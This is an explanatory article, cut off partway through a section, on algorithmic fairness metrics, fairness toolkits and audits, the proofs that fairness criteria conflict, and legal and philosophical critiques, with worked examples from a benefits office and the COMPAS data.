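# The limits of algorithmic fairness metrics and checklist-based fairness audits

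## What fairness metrics, toolkits and audits are

Employers, banks, courts and welfare offices use algorithms to score people, and use the scores to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, bail or a visit from an inspector. Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether such systems treat some groups worse than others, usually by race, sex, age or disability. In practice, most of this work is statistical. A fairness metric is a statistic that compares an algorithm's decisions or errors across groups. A fairness toolkit is software that computes these metrics and offers methods to reduce the gaps they show. A bias audit examines a system for unequal treatment of groups, often using only a set list of statistics. Organisations usually use one of these to find out whether their algorithm is fair, or to be able to tell others that it is.

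### The metrics

All the arithmetic here uses one invented example. A benefits office runs 2,000 applications through an algorithm that predicts which ones contain a mistake, and sends an investigator to every applicant whose score passes a threshold. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Suppose somebody later checks all 2,000 applications by hand and establishes which ones do contain a mistake.

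| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and there was a mistake (true positives, TP) | 90 | 180 |
| Flagged, but there was no mistake (false positives, FP) | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged, but there was a mistake (false negatives, FN) | 110 | 220 |
| Not flagged, and there was no mistake (true negatives, TN) | 740 | 480 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this layout a confusion matrix. "Positive" only means that the algorithm flagged the application, which here is bad news for the applicant. The common metrics are fractions calculated from the counts in the cells.

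| Statistic | Formula | A | B | Question it answers | Whose true outcome it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 15% | 30% | What share of the group does the algorithm flag? | Nobody's |
| Impact ratio | selection rate / highest selection rate | 0.5 | 1.0 | How does that share compare with the most flagged group's? | Nobody's |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 7.5% | 20% | Of the people with no mistake, what share does it flag? | Everyone's |
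| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% | Of the people it flags, what share had no mistake? | Flagged people's |
| False positive share | FP / all | 6% | 12% | Of the whole group, what share does it flag wrongly? | Flagged people's |
| Calibration at the threshold | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% | Does a flag mean the same thing in both groups? | Flagged people's |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the algorithm is meant to predict. Here it is 20% in group A (200 of 1,000) and 40% in group B.

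The false positive rate starts from blameless applicants. The algorithm flags 60 of the 800 in group A and 120 of the 600 in group B, so a blameless person in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation. The false discovery rate starts from flagged applicants, and by that measure the groups look identical, since four flags in ten are wrong in each. A defender of the algorithm can quote the 40% and a critic can quote the 7.5% and the 20%, and both have done their sums correctly. (Unequal base rates make some conflict of this kind unavoidable, as several proofs show.)

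The four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline for employment, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Such a ratio prompts scrutiny but does not prove unlawful discrimination. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) used the same threshold in a formal definition of disparate impact for machine learning. Whether an algorithm passes can depend on which outcome the analyst counts as selection. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 if being flagged counts as selection. If being cleared counts instead, the algorithm clears 85% of group A and 70% of group B, so the ratio is 0.82 and the algorithm passes.

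The last row of the table shows only part of calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score as well calibrated if, at every value *s* of the score *S*, the probability of the outcome is the same in both groups: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group B), where *Y* = 1 means that the person has the predicted outcome. The condition in the table, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, pools everyone above the threshold and compares how often the flags are right. A score can be well calibrated and still fail predictive parity. Suppose a score flags people at two values, 0.5 and 0.9, and in both groups exactly 50% and 90% of the people at those values have the outcome. If group A has 100 people at each value, 140 of its 200 flags are correct, or 70%. If group B has 150 people at 0.5 and 50 at 0.9, 120 of its 200 flags are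 correct, or 60%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through a similar case with a threshold of 0.49. The share of correct flags depends on how the scores are distributed within each group as well as on what each score means. If the score can take only two values, one on each side of the threshold, calibration guarantees predictive parity.

The main practical difference between fairness metrics is whether computing them requires knowing the true outcome. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) separates metrics that describe only who gets selected from metrics that count errors, and all the error metrics require this knowledge. An employer can compute an impact ratio from its own records of who applied and who got an interview, but it will probably never learn whether the people it turned away would have done the job well. This is one reason auditors favour the impact ratio. Some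 error metrics can be computed with only partial knowledge of outcomes. A benefits office that investigates only flagged applications learns which flags were wrong, so it can compute the false discovery rate and the false positive share. It cannot compute the false positive rate, because it doesn't know how many of the people it left alone were blameless.

Which error matters depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a punishment or an inspection, Saleiro and colleagues advise looking at false positives. If it leads to help, the people to worry about are those the algorithm missed. If the same counts came from a programme that offers housing support to people at risk of eviction, the relevant figure might be the false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged people who needed help. It is 13% in group A and 31% in group B.

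Aequitas assigns a pass or fail on any of these metrics by dividing a group's figure by that of a reference group and checking whether the ratio falls between a limit τ and 1/τ. If τ is 0.8, the acceptable range is 0.8 to 1.25. In the benefits example, the false discovery rate passes with a ratio of exactly 1, and the false positive rate fails with a ratio of 2.67. The user chooses the metric, the limit and the reference group, which may be the largest group, a historically favoured one or the group with the lowest value on the metric.

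### The toolkits

Three open-source toolkits come up often in this literature: IBM's AI Fairness 360; Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft in 2018 and moved to independent governance in 2021; and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. All three start with much the same steps. To examine the benefits office, a user would load a file with one row per applicant and specify which column holds the algorithm's decision and which holds the true outcome. The user then names the protected attribute, which is the column used to divide people into groups, and the software computes the metrics for each group. If a gap looks too large, some toolkits can apply a correction, and the user then recomputes the metrics.

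The toolkits differ in breadth. AI Fairness 360 launched with 71 metrics and nine correction methods, and it requires the user to declare which group is "privileged" and which outcome is "favorable" (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*). Fairlearn's central tool recomputes any performance measure, such as an error rate, for each group in the population. The original Aequitas had no correction methods. It needs only a model's predictions and the true labels, not access to the model, and *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German-language overview, therefore describes it as suitable for outside auditors. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it before release complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. The developers responded with a decision tree whose questions include whether the planned intervention will help or hurt people.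 *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a later release that added 15 methods for training and adjusting models.

Corrections come in at one of three points:

- Before training, a method changes the data, for instance by giving more weight to examples from one combination of group and outcome and less to another.
- During training, a method adds a fairness condition to what the model tries to achieve, so that it accepts some loss of accuracy in return for a smaller gap.
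- After training, a method leaves the model alone and adjusts its output, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

In the benefits example, the office could raise group B's threshold until the algorithm wrongly flagged 45 of the group's 600 blameless applicants instead of 120. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 7.5%. The algorithm would also miss more of group B's mistakes, and investigations would be as unpleasant as before for the people still investigated.

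Bellamy and colleagues compared the methods on standard datasets, averaging over 25 random splits of each. On US census income records, with race as the protected attribute, reweighting the training data narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. A method that gives favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group in borderline cases also narrowed them, but accuracy dropped significantly. The fairness metrics varied far more from split to split than accuracy did, and they varied most on the smallest dataset, 1,000 German credit records, so a single fairness figure from a small sample may be unreliable.

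The toolkits' makers acknowledge the limits of their tools. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) write in *Fairlearn* that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, and that the right response is sometimes to argue against deploying it. Bellamy and colleagues concede that their metrics address who receives which benefits, which is only part of fairness. IBM recommends its toolkit only for allocation and risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*).

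### Audits

An audit is supposed to back the numbers a toolkit produces with someone's judgement, and it matters whose. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation conducts on its own system, second-party audits, which it hires a contractor to do, and third-party audits, which are done by outsiders with no contract with the developer. In plainer terms, these are internal, commissioned and independent audits.

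Internal auditors have the best access to code and data, and are well placed to get problems fixed. Amazon, for example, dropped an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as the press reported in 2018. But companies seldom publish such reviews, and outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Independent auditors can publish what they like, but must often work with whatever data they can get. The best-known example is a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white ones.

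Commissioned audits fall between the two. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, describes two at companies that screen job candidates. At pymetrics, academics working as contractors examined the code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and its employees had co-written it. At HireVue, the consultancy ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes clear precedents for auditors' judgement suffering because the audited party selects, pays or employs them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on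 audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that about two thirds were only concepts or proposals.

The pymetrics and HireVue cases also differ in method, which is a separate matter from who pays. Some audits work through a fixed list of tests. Others are closer to an open inquiry, in which the auditor reads, asks around and follows up whatever looks wrong. A checklist audit is the pure form of the fixed kind, judged by whether a set list of tests or documents is complete. With a fixed list, two auditors should get the same answer, and a company cannot steer them away from an awkward question that is on it. But an audit that only follows the list can miss harms that aren't on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the safety of the most capable AI systems and not fairness, recommends a standard process that leaves auditors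 free to choose methods and change the scope as problems emerge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also about AI safety, distinguishes checking whether a company follows its policy from assessing whether the policy's controls work.

### Kinds of harm, and false assurance

None of the fractions above is in itself a reason to object. Statistical criteria show differences between groups, and *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, treats why anyone should object to those differences as a separate moral question. To answer it, we have to start with what happens to people.

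A harm of allocation is the loss of something a system hands out, such as a job, a loan or a benefit. Weerts and colleagues add quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for one group, such as computer vision that makes more errors on images of darker-skinned women than on images of lighter-skinned men. Fairlearn concentrates on these two kinds, and a confusion matrix suits them well enough. An image generator that draws cleaners with dark skin and managers with light skin causes a harm of representation by spreading a stereotype, but no applicant has lost anything and there may be no true outcome to compare the images with.

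Harms of burden are what a system puts people through before a decision is made. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a system that flagged applications for investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit the home. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection, but earlier reporting had found that such investigations can be stressful or even traumatising. The false positive share captures part of this burden because it measures the proportion of the whole group that was wrongly flagged, but it does not measure how bad each investigation was.

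Now suppose that the invented benefits office helps people correct their mistakes and eventually pays every applicant. An auditor who computes the impact ratio on payments gets a perfect 1.0, and the office announces that its system treats both groups equally. But investigators have gone through the affairs of 180 blameless people, 120 of them from group B. The office's announcement is an example of false assurance, which is confidence that a system is fair based on a check that could not have detected the harm in question. Accurate records and a careful auditor would not prevent this, because the mistake is to conclude from equal payments that the whole system is fair. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh warned in 2021 that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms", a passage quoted in Thirunahari's slides on *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source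 Fairness Toolkits*.

### The case for metrics

Fairness metrics are still useful, and many organisations have never calculated any. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Once the decisions and group labels are in one file, a selection rate for each group takes very little work to calculate, and it can expose a gap that nobody had noticed.

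Metrics also allow comparisons, including between an algorithm and what it replaces. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that a large US city planned to use to select 150 people likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000, and offer them preventive help. The model's false omission rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. The paper reports that the city's existing rule of thumb, which ranked people by their recent contacts with the justice system, was more biased by the same test, but readers can't check this because the paper gives no detailed bias figures for the rule. The rule was also less accurate, with 43% of its 150 picks correct, against 73% of the model's.

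Another of their audits, of a model that predicted which patients of an HIV clinic would drop out of care, includes figures for both the model and a set of rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgement. Compared with the rules, the model lowered the false omission rate from 10% to 8.9% for men and from 6.4% to 5.7% for women. Aequitas expresses disparities as ratios, and the ratio between the men's and women's rates stayed at 1.56. The ratio between white and African-American patients fell from 1.39 to 1.19.

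## Mathematical proofs that fairness metrics conflict

In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS reoffending score, reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was fair to Black defendants. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as a flag for reoffending risk.

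| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a flag against them. Northpointe replied that a flag was right about equally often in both groups. Both calculations were correct, and both come from the same eight counts. (Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a problem in the two-year files, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The mathematics below doesn't depend on them.)

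### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an algorithm whose flags are right equally often in both groups cannot also have equal error rates in both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP). It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
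- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of people with the predicted property whom the algorithm fails to flag, FN / (TP + FN).
- FPR is the false positive rate.

The derivation starts with a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* have the property. The algorithm correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so the number of false positives is *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the property gives the false positive rate.

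Suppose an algorithm screens two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 70% of its flags are correct and it misses 30% of the people it should flag. In the first group, it correctly flags 350 of 500 people. Those are 70% of its flags, so it makes 500 flags in total, 150 of them on innocent people. The group has 500 innocent people, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, it correctly flags 140 of 200 people and makes 200 flags in total, 60 of them on innocent people. This group has 800 innocent people, so its false positive rate is only 7.5%.

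The ratio between those two rates is 4, the same as the ratio between the two values of *p*/(1 − *p*), 1 and 0.25. When predictive values and miss rates are equal, the base rates alone determine that ratio. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and this ratio can be factored in the same way. Base rates contribute a factor of 1.63, and the lower miss rate among Black defendants contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value of their flags reduces the gap by a factor of 0.85. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable for any score with equal predictive value, but not the particular imbalance found in COMPAS.

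A designer has to give up one of the three equalities, and Chouldechova considers each option. The first keeps predictive values and false positive rates equal and lets miss rates differ. To lower its Black false positive rate to the white rate this way, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The second, used in the invented example, keeps predictive values and miss rates equal and lets false positive rates differ. COMPAS fits neither description, since both its error rates differ between the groups. The third, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in at least some cases, equalises both error rates and lets predictive values differ. In the invented example, that could mean raising the second group's false positive rate to 30%. The algorithm would then wrongly flag 240 people in that group to catch the same 140, and a flag would be right 70% of the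 time in the first group and 37% in the second. Anyone acting on the flags would have good reason to take them less seriously in the second group.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect sentences. If a flag adds ten months to a sentence, the average difference in sentence length between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is ten months times the gap in false positive rates, or about two months on the COMPAS figures. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

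### The theorem for risk scores

COMPAS produces a score, and someone else decides where to draw the line. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without any line at all. They consider scores that are meant as probabilities and impose three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in a stricter form than Chouldechova's: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score.
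- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. It holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

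To see the core of the proof, let *x* be the average score of people in a group who lack the property and *y* the average score of those who have it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and a quarter of 1 − *y*. That is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

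Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a model can meet them by giving everybody the same score, which is useless. Equal base rates in a dataset may also be an artefact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

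The theorem rules out only exact equality on all three conditions at once. It does not imply, as people often assume, that fairness on one metric must come at the expense of fairness on another, because a better predictor can narrow several gaps together. Suppose that in the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, predictive value rises from 70% to 90% in both groups and the miss rate falls from 30% to 10%. The false positive rates then drop from 30% and 7.5% to 10% and 2.5%. The gap shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, and innocent people in both groups are better off. The ratio between the two rates is still 4, however, so an auditor who measures disparity as a ratio will see no improvement.

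The result also concerns yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives conditions under which it carries over to predictions of a quantity and conditions under which it does not.

### Longer checklists

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a model is fair. An auditor who responds to a conflict among three metrics by accepting approximate results on a much longer list therefore still can't certify fairness. The title comes from the slogan of the Pokémon games, "gotta catch 'em all".

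Most criteria compare the average of some quantity across two groups. An audit that compares only average scores will pass a model that gives everyone in one group a 50 and splits the other group evenly between 20 and 80. Comparing the spread of scores would reveal this difference, but two groups can match in both average and spread and still differ in other ways. In the proof, the difference between the groups' data is a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion measures that vector along one direction. A list of *m* criteria therefore covers at most *m* dimensions. If the groups' data differ but every criterion on the list shows no gap, the difference must lie outside the dimensions the list covers.

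This result holds even when base rates are equal, a case the older theorems exempt. It also holds if auditors accept a gap of up to ε on each of *m* independent criteria: some criterion off the list is still violated whenever the total difference between the groups is larger than √*m* × ε. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst difference that could remain, but never to zero.

The proof has a weakness as an argument about fairness, because it counts every difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, including differences nobody would object to, such as how far applicants live from the office. A finite list of criteria therefore cannot prove that a model is fair, but the mathematics can't show how often the unlisted differences matter.

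### Equal thresholds, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the conflicting metrics are poor measures of fairness, which would make the theorems matter less. Their argument rests mainly on a statistical problem called inframarginality.

The benefits office, with base rates of 20% and 40%, could have different false positive rates for the two groups even if it knew every applicant's true risk of having made a mistake. In a simple case, this risk is either 10% or 60%, and the office investigates everyone above 50%. Group A has 200 people at the higher risk and 800 at the lower, while group B has 600 and 400. The office treats people with the same risk the same way, but it investigates 80 of the 800 blameless people in group A and 240 of the 600 in group B, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%.

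Group B's error rate is higher because more of its members are at 60% risk, and four in ten of those turn out to be blameless. The office does not hold group B to a harsher standard. Discrimination depends on the threshold a person has to cross, whereas an error rate averages over everyone on one side of that threshold. To lower group B's rate to 10%, the office would have to stop investigating 450 people in the group who are at the same risk as people it investigates in group A.

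Corbett-Davies and Goel made the same calculation on the Broward County data, using estimated risk of rearrest for a violent offence. If a court detained everyone above 25%, equalising false positive rates with the least loss would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence of the 2018 text reverses these figures, but only this order fits its discussion of who faces the stricter rule.) The court would then jail some white defendants whose risk it considers acceptable. And if the victims of violent crime mostly live in the same communities as the offenders, Black communities would bear the harm from the more lenient rule.

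The false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk scores for Black defendants progressively less accurate by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together and giving them the group's average score. When the two groups' false positive rates became equal, the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. Their area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. In another of their examples, prosecutors start charging large numbers of Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because their risk is low. No defendant is treated better, but the false positive rate drops because it is calculated over more people who don't reoffend. With group B's figures, 600 extra arrests of people who don't go on to reoffend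 would halve the rate from 40% to 20%.

Calibration, the criterion on Northpointe's side of the argument, is also flawed. A bank that wants to turn down Black applicants could base its scores on postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore regard the impossibility theorems mostly as conflicts between flawed criteria. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

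That recommendation needs accurate outcome data and assumes that a mistake harms each person about equally. Both authors acknowledge that either condition can fail. Inframarginality also does not excuse every gap in error rates, since a gap may come from a lower threshold for one group or from a poor model. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less inframarginality, and that an inaccurate one always has some. An organisation with a large gap should still find out whether better information would reduce it.

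According to a theorem in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the best decision rule that equalises predictive values, so that both flags and non-flags are equally reliable across groups, is unfair within all but one of the groups. One such rule sets a risk threshold in the affected group and decides at random for everyone above it, so two people with the same risk can get different decisions.

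### When a fairness constraint hurts the group it protects

All these metrics describe a single moment. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to people afterwards, using a model of a bank that lends to two groups. When a borrower repays, their credit score rises and the bank makes a profit; when a borrower defaults, their score falls and the bank loses money.

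In a hypothetical example of the model, a bank makes $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. A borrower's score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after a default. Group A, the disadvantaged group, has 100 members.

| Members of group A | Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +$500 | +35 |
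| 30 | 70% | −$500 | +5 |
| 50 | 40% | −$2,000 | −40 |

Group B has 900 members, of whom 80% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 40% chance. Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends to the top 80% of group B and to 20 people in group A, and group A's average score rises by 7 points. If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the bank keeps lending to 80% of group B, because that group is much larger and more profitable, and approves 80% of group A too. Thirty of the new borrowers have only a 40% chance of repaying, and group A's average score falls by 3.5 points. If the regulator instead requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, the bank lends to about 85 people in group A, and the group's average score falls slightly more, by 5.6 points.

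Liu and colleagues prove that, depending on the numbers, each constraint can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither constraint is always better. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can even lead the bank to lend less to the group than it would with no constraint. In their model, lending for profit alone never lowers the average, but this depends on the assumption that the bank has more to lose from a bad loan than the borrower does. In the example, loans to the 30 people in the middle row would help them but cost the bank money, so a constraint that moderately increased lending would help the group. Lending to the top 50 people raises group A's average by 8.5 points and costs the bank $15,000. Liu and colleagues propose directly maximising the group's improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit.

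"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests its model on US credit scores from 2003 and reports results consistent with the theory. It also finds that fairness constraints do harm in fewer situations if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, which is one of the usual reasons for wanting a constraint. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refused loan does not change the applicant's score. It therefore proves that a bank can satisfy a fairness metric and still leave the protected group worse off, but it does not estimate how often real lenders do so.

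### Tolerances and other ways round

In practice, hardly anyone demands exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem is much less restrictive once small gaps between groups are acceptable. They searched every combination of false positive rate, miss rate and predictive value in whole percentage points, for every pair of base rates. They found 3,640 workable combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points was generally enough when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

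Chouldechova had already noted that allowing a small difference in predictive value between groups makes it possible to bring their error rates much closer together, and the COMPAS figures support this. With the Broward County base rates, the identity permits predictive values of 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, miss rates of 50% and 45%, and false positive rates of about 30% and 25%. Every gap is then within 5 points. However, the score would miss half of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, and the court would probably need a separate threshold for each race, which may not be legal.

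Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Their proof doesn't rule out passing a 5-point test with data far from both conditions. Whether that is possible depends heavily on the size of the base-rate gap. The groups with base rates of 50% and 20% can pass at a level of accuracy that few predictions about people reach. If predictive values are 92% and 87% and the miss rate is 10% in both groups, the false positive rates are 7.8% and 3.4%.

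Bell and colleagues also ran a test on real records, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and US census data. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, they used a solver to search for a set of people to select that kept all three metrics within a small tolerance. The solver failed for only three combinations. One was a German exam where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. It succeeded for long commutes by race, although the gap there was wider, at 21 points. This seems to be because the commuting base rates were closer to 50%, which leaves more room to satisfy all three metrics.

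The solver was given the true outcomes, which a real model does not have. The test therefore proves that suitable selections exist, but does not show whether anyone can find them with the information available at the time of the decision. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) makes this objection and offers a method limited to what is achievable with each group's data. Bell and colleagues describe finding such models as the important next step. They add that dividing people into finer groups, such as by race and sex together, generally widens the gaps in base rates and leaves fewer solutions.

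*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* summarises another way around the conflict, by Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the risk score calibrated and equalise error rates later, when someone turns scores into decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to the decision rule, for instance by complying more when a violation is more likely to have consequences, a designer can construct a rule that has both equal predictive values and equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so unless prediction is perfect, such a rule has to make the groups' base rates equal. This is also an existence proof, and it relies on people knowing the rule and reacting as the model assumes.

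### What proofs can show about practice

If base rates differ and flags are right equally often in both groups, the error rates must differ. An auditor who knows the base rates and miss rates can use the identity to calculate the gap in false positive rates. A company that publishes only the share of flags that are correct has therefore left out a gap it could have calculated. If an audit reports exact equality on every metric for an imperfect model and groups with unequal base rates, someone has made a mistake.

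The proofs don't establish whether the data are accurate, and the identity holds even for inaccurate data. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the Broward County records show only rearrests. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from the other, the measured base rates and error rates are wrong.

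The theorems also take the decision itself as given, such as the choice to jail people who are flagged rather than help them get to court. The researcher Ben Green's response to the impossibility result starts with that choice. The size of the trade-offs in a working system has to be measured, and Amsterdam tested this on real applicants in its trial of a welfare algorithm.

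## Legal and philosophical arguments about what metrics leave out

Every fairness metric starts from a table of decisions and outcomes. Some lawyers, philosophers and sociologists argue that much of what makes a decision fair or unfair is missing from that table. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make one of the best-known versions of this argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They hold that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so calling a piece of software fair on its own is a mistake. Programmers learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, a habit known as abstraction. The paper names five traps this habit leads to.

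The framing trap means leaving part of the system out of the analysis. A court's risk tool makes a recommendation, but a judge decides. Suppose the tool flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If judges then jail everyone it flags in group B but release a third of those it flags in group A, 30% of group B and 20% of group A end up in jail.

The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it was not designed for. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Code that equalises one type of error may suit a court, where a false positive keeps someone locked up, but be of little use to an employer screening résumés,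 where a false positive leads to one extra interview.

The formalism trap is the mistake of assuming that a formula can capture everything a word like "discrimination" means. For example, an employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires her for another reason may not, even though the two dismissals look identical in a table of outcomes.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people who use it. Judges punish for several reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, but a risk score estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend. Judges who see the scores every day may come to care more about locking up dangerous people and less about the other aims.

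The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. If defendants miss court dates mainly because they are poor, a more accurate tool for predicting who will miss one may be the wrong thing to build.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems," by Selbst and colleagues, offers arguments and examples but does not measure how often developers fall into the traps it describes. More measurement can address some of these problems. A court can count detentions as well as risk flags, and can compare sentences before and after it introduces a risk score. The paper recommends widening the analysis to include at least one social element, and does not reject mathematical definitions outright. But counting dismissals cannot show why an employer fired someone, and a metric computed on a system's decisions cannot show whether anyone should have built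 the system.

### The four-fifths rule and its copies in software

The four-fifths rule predates the federal guidelines that made it famous. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance California issued in 1972. According to one account, the drafters wanted a proper statistical test but knew the state's enforcement staff could not run one, so they settled on 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%.

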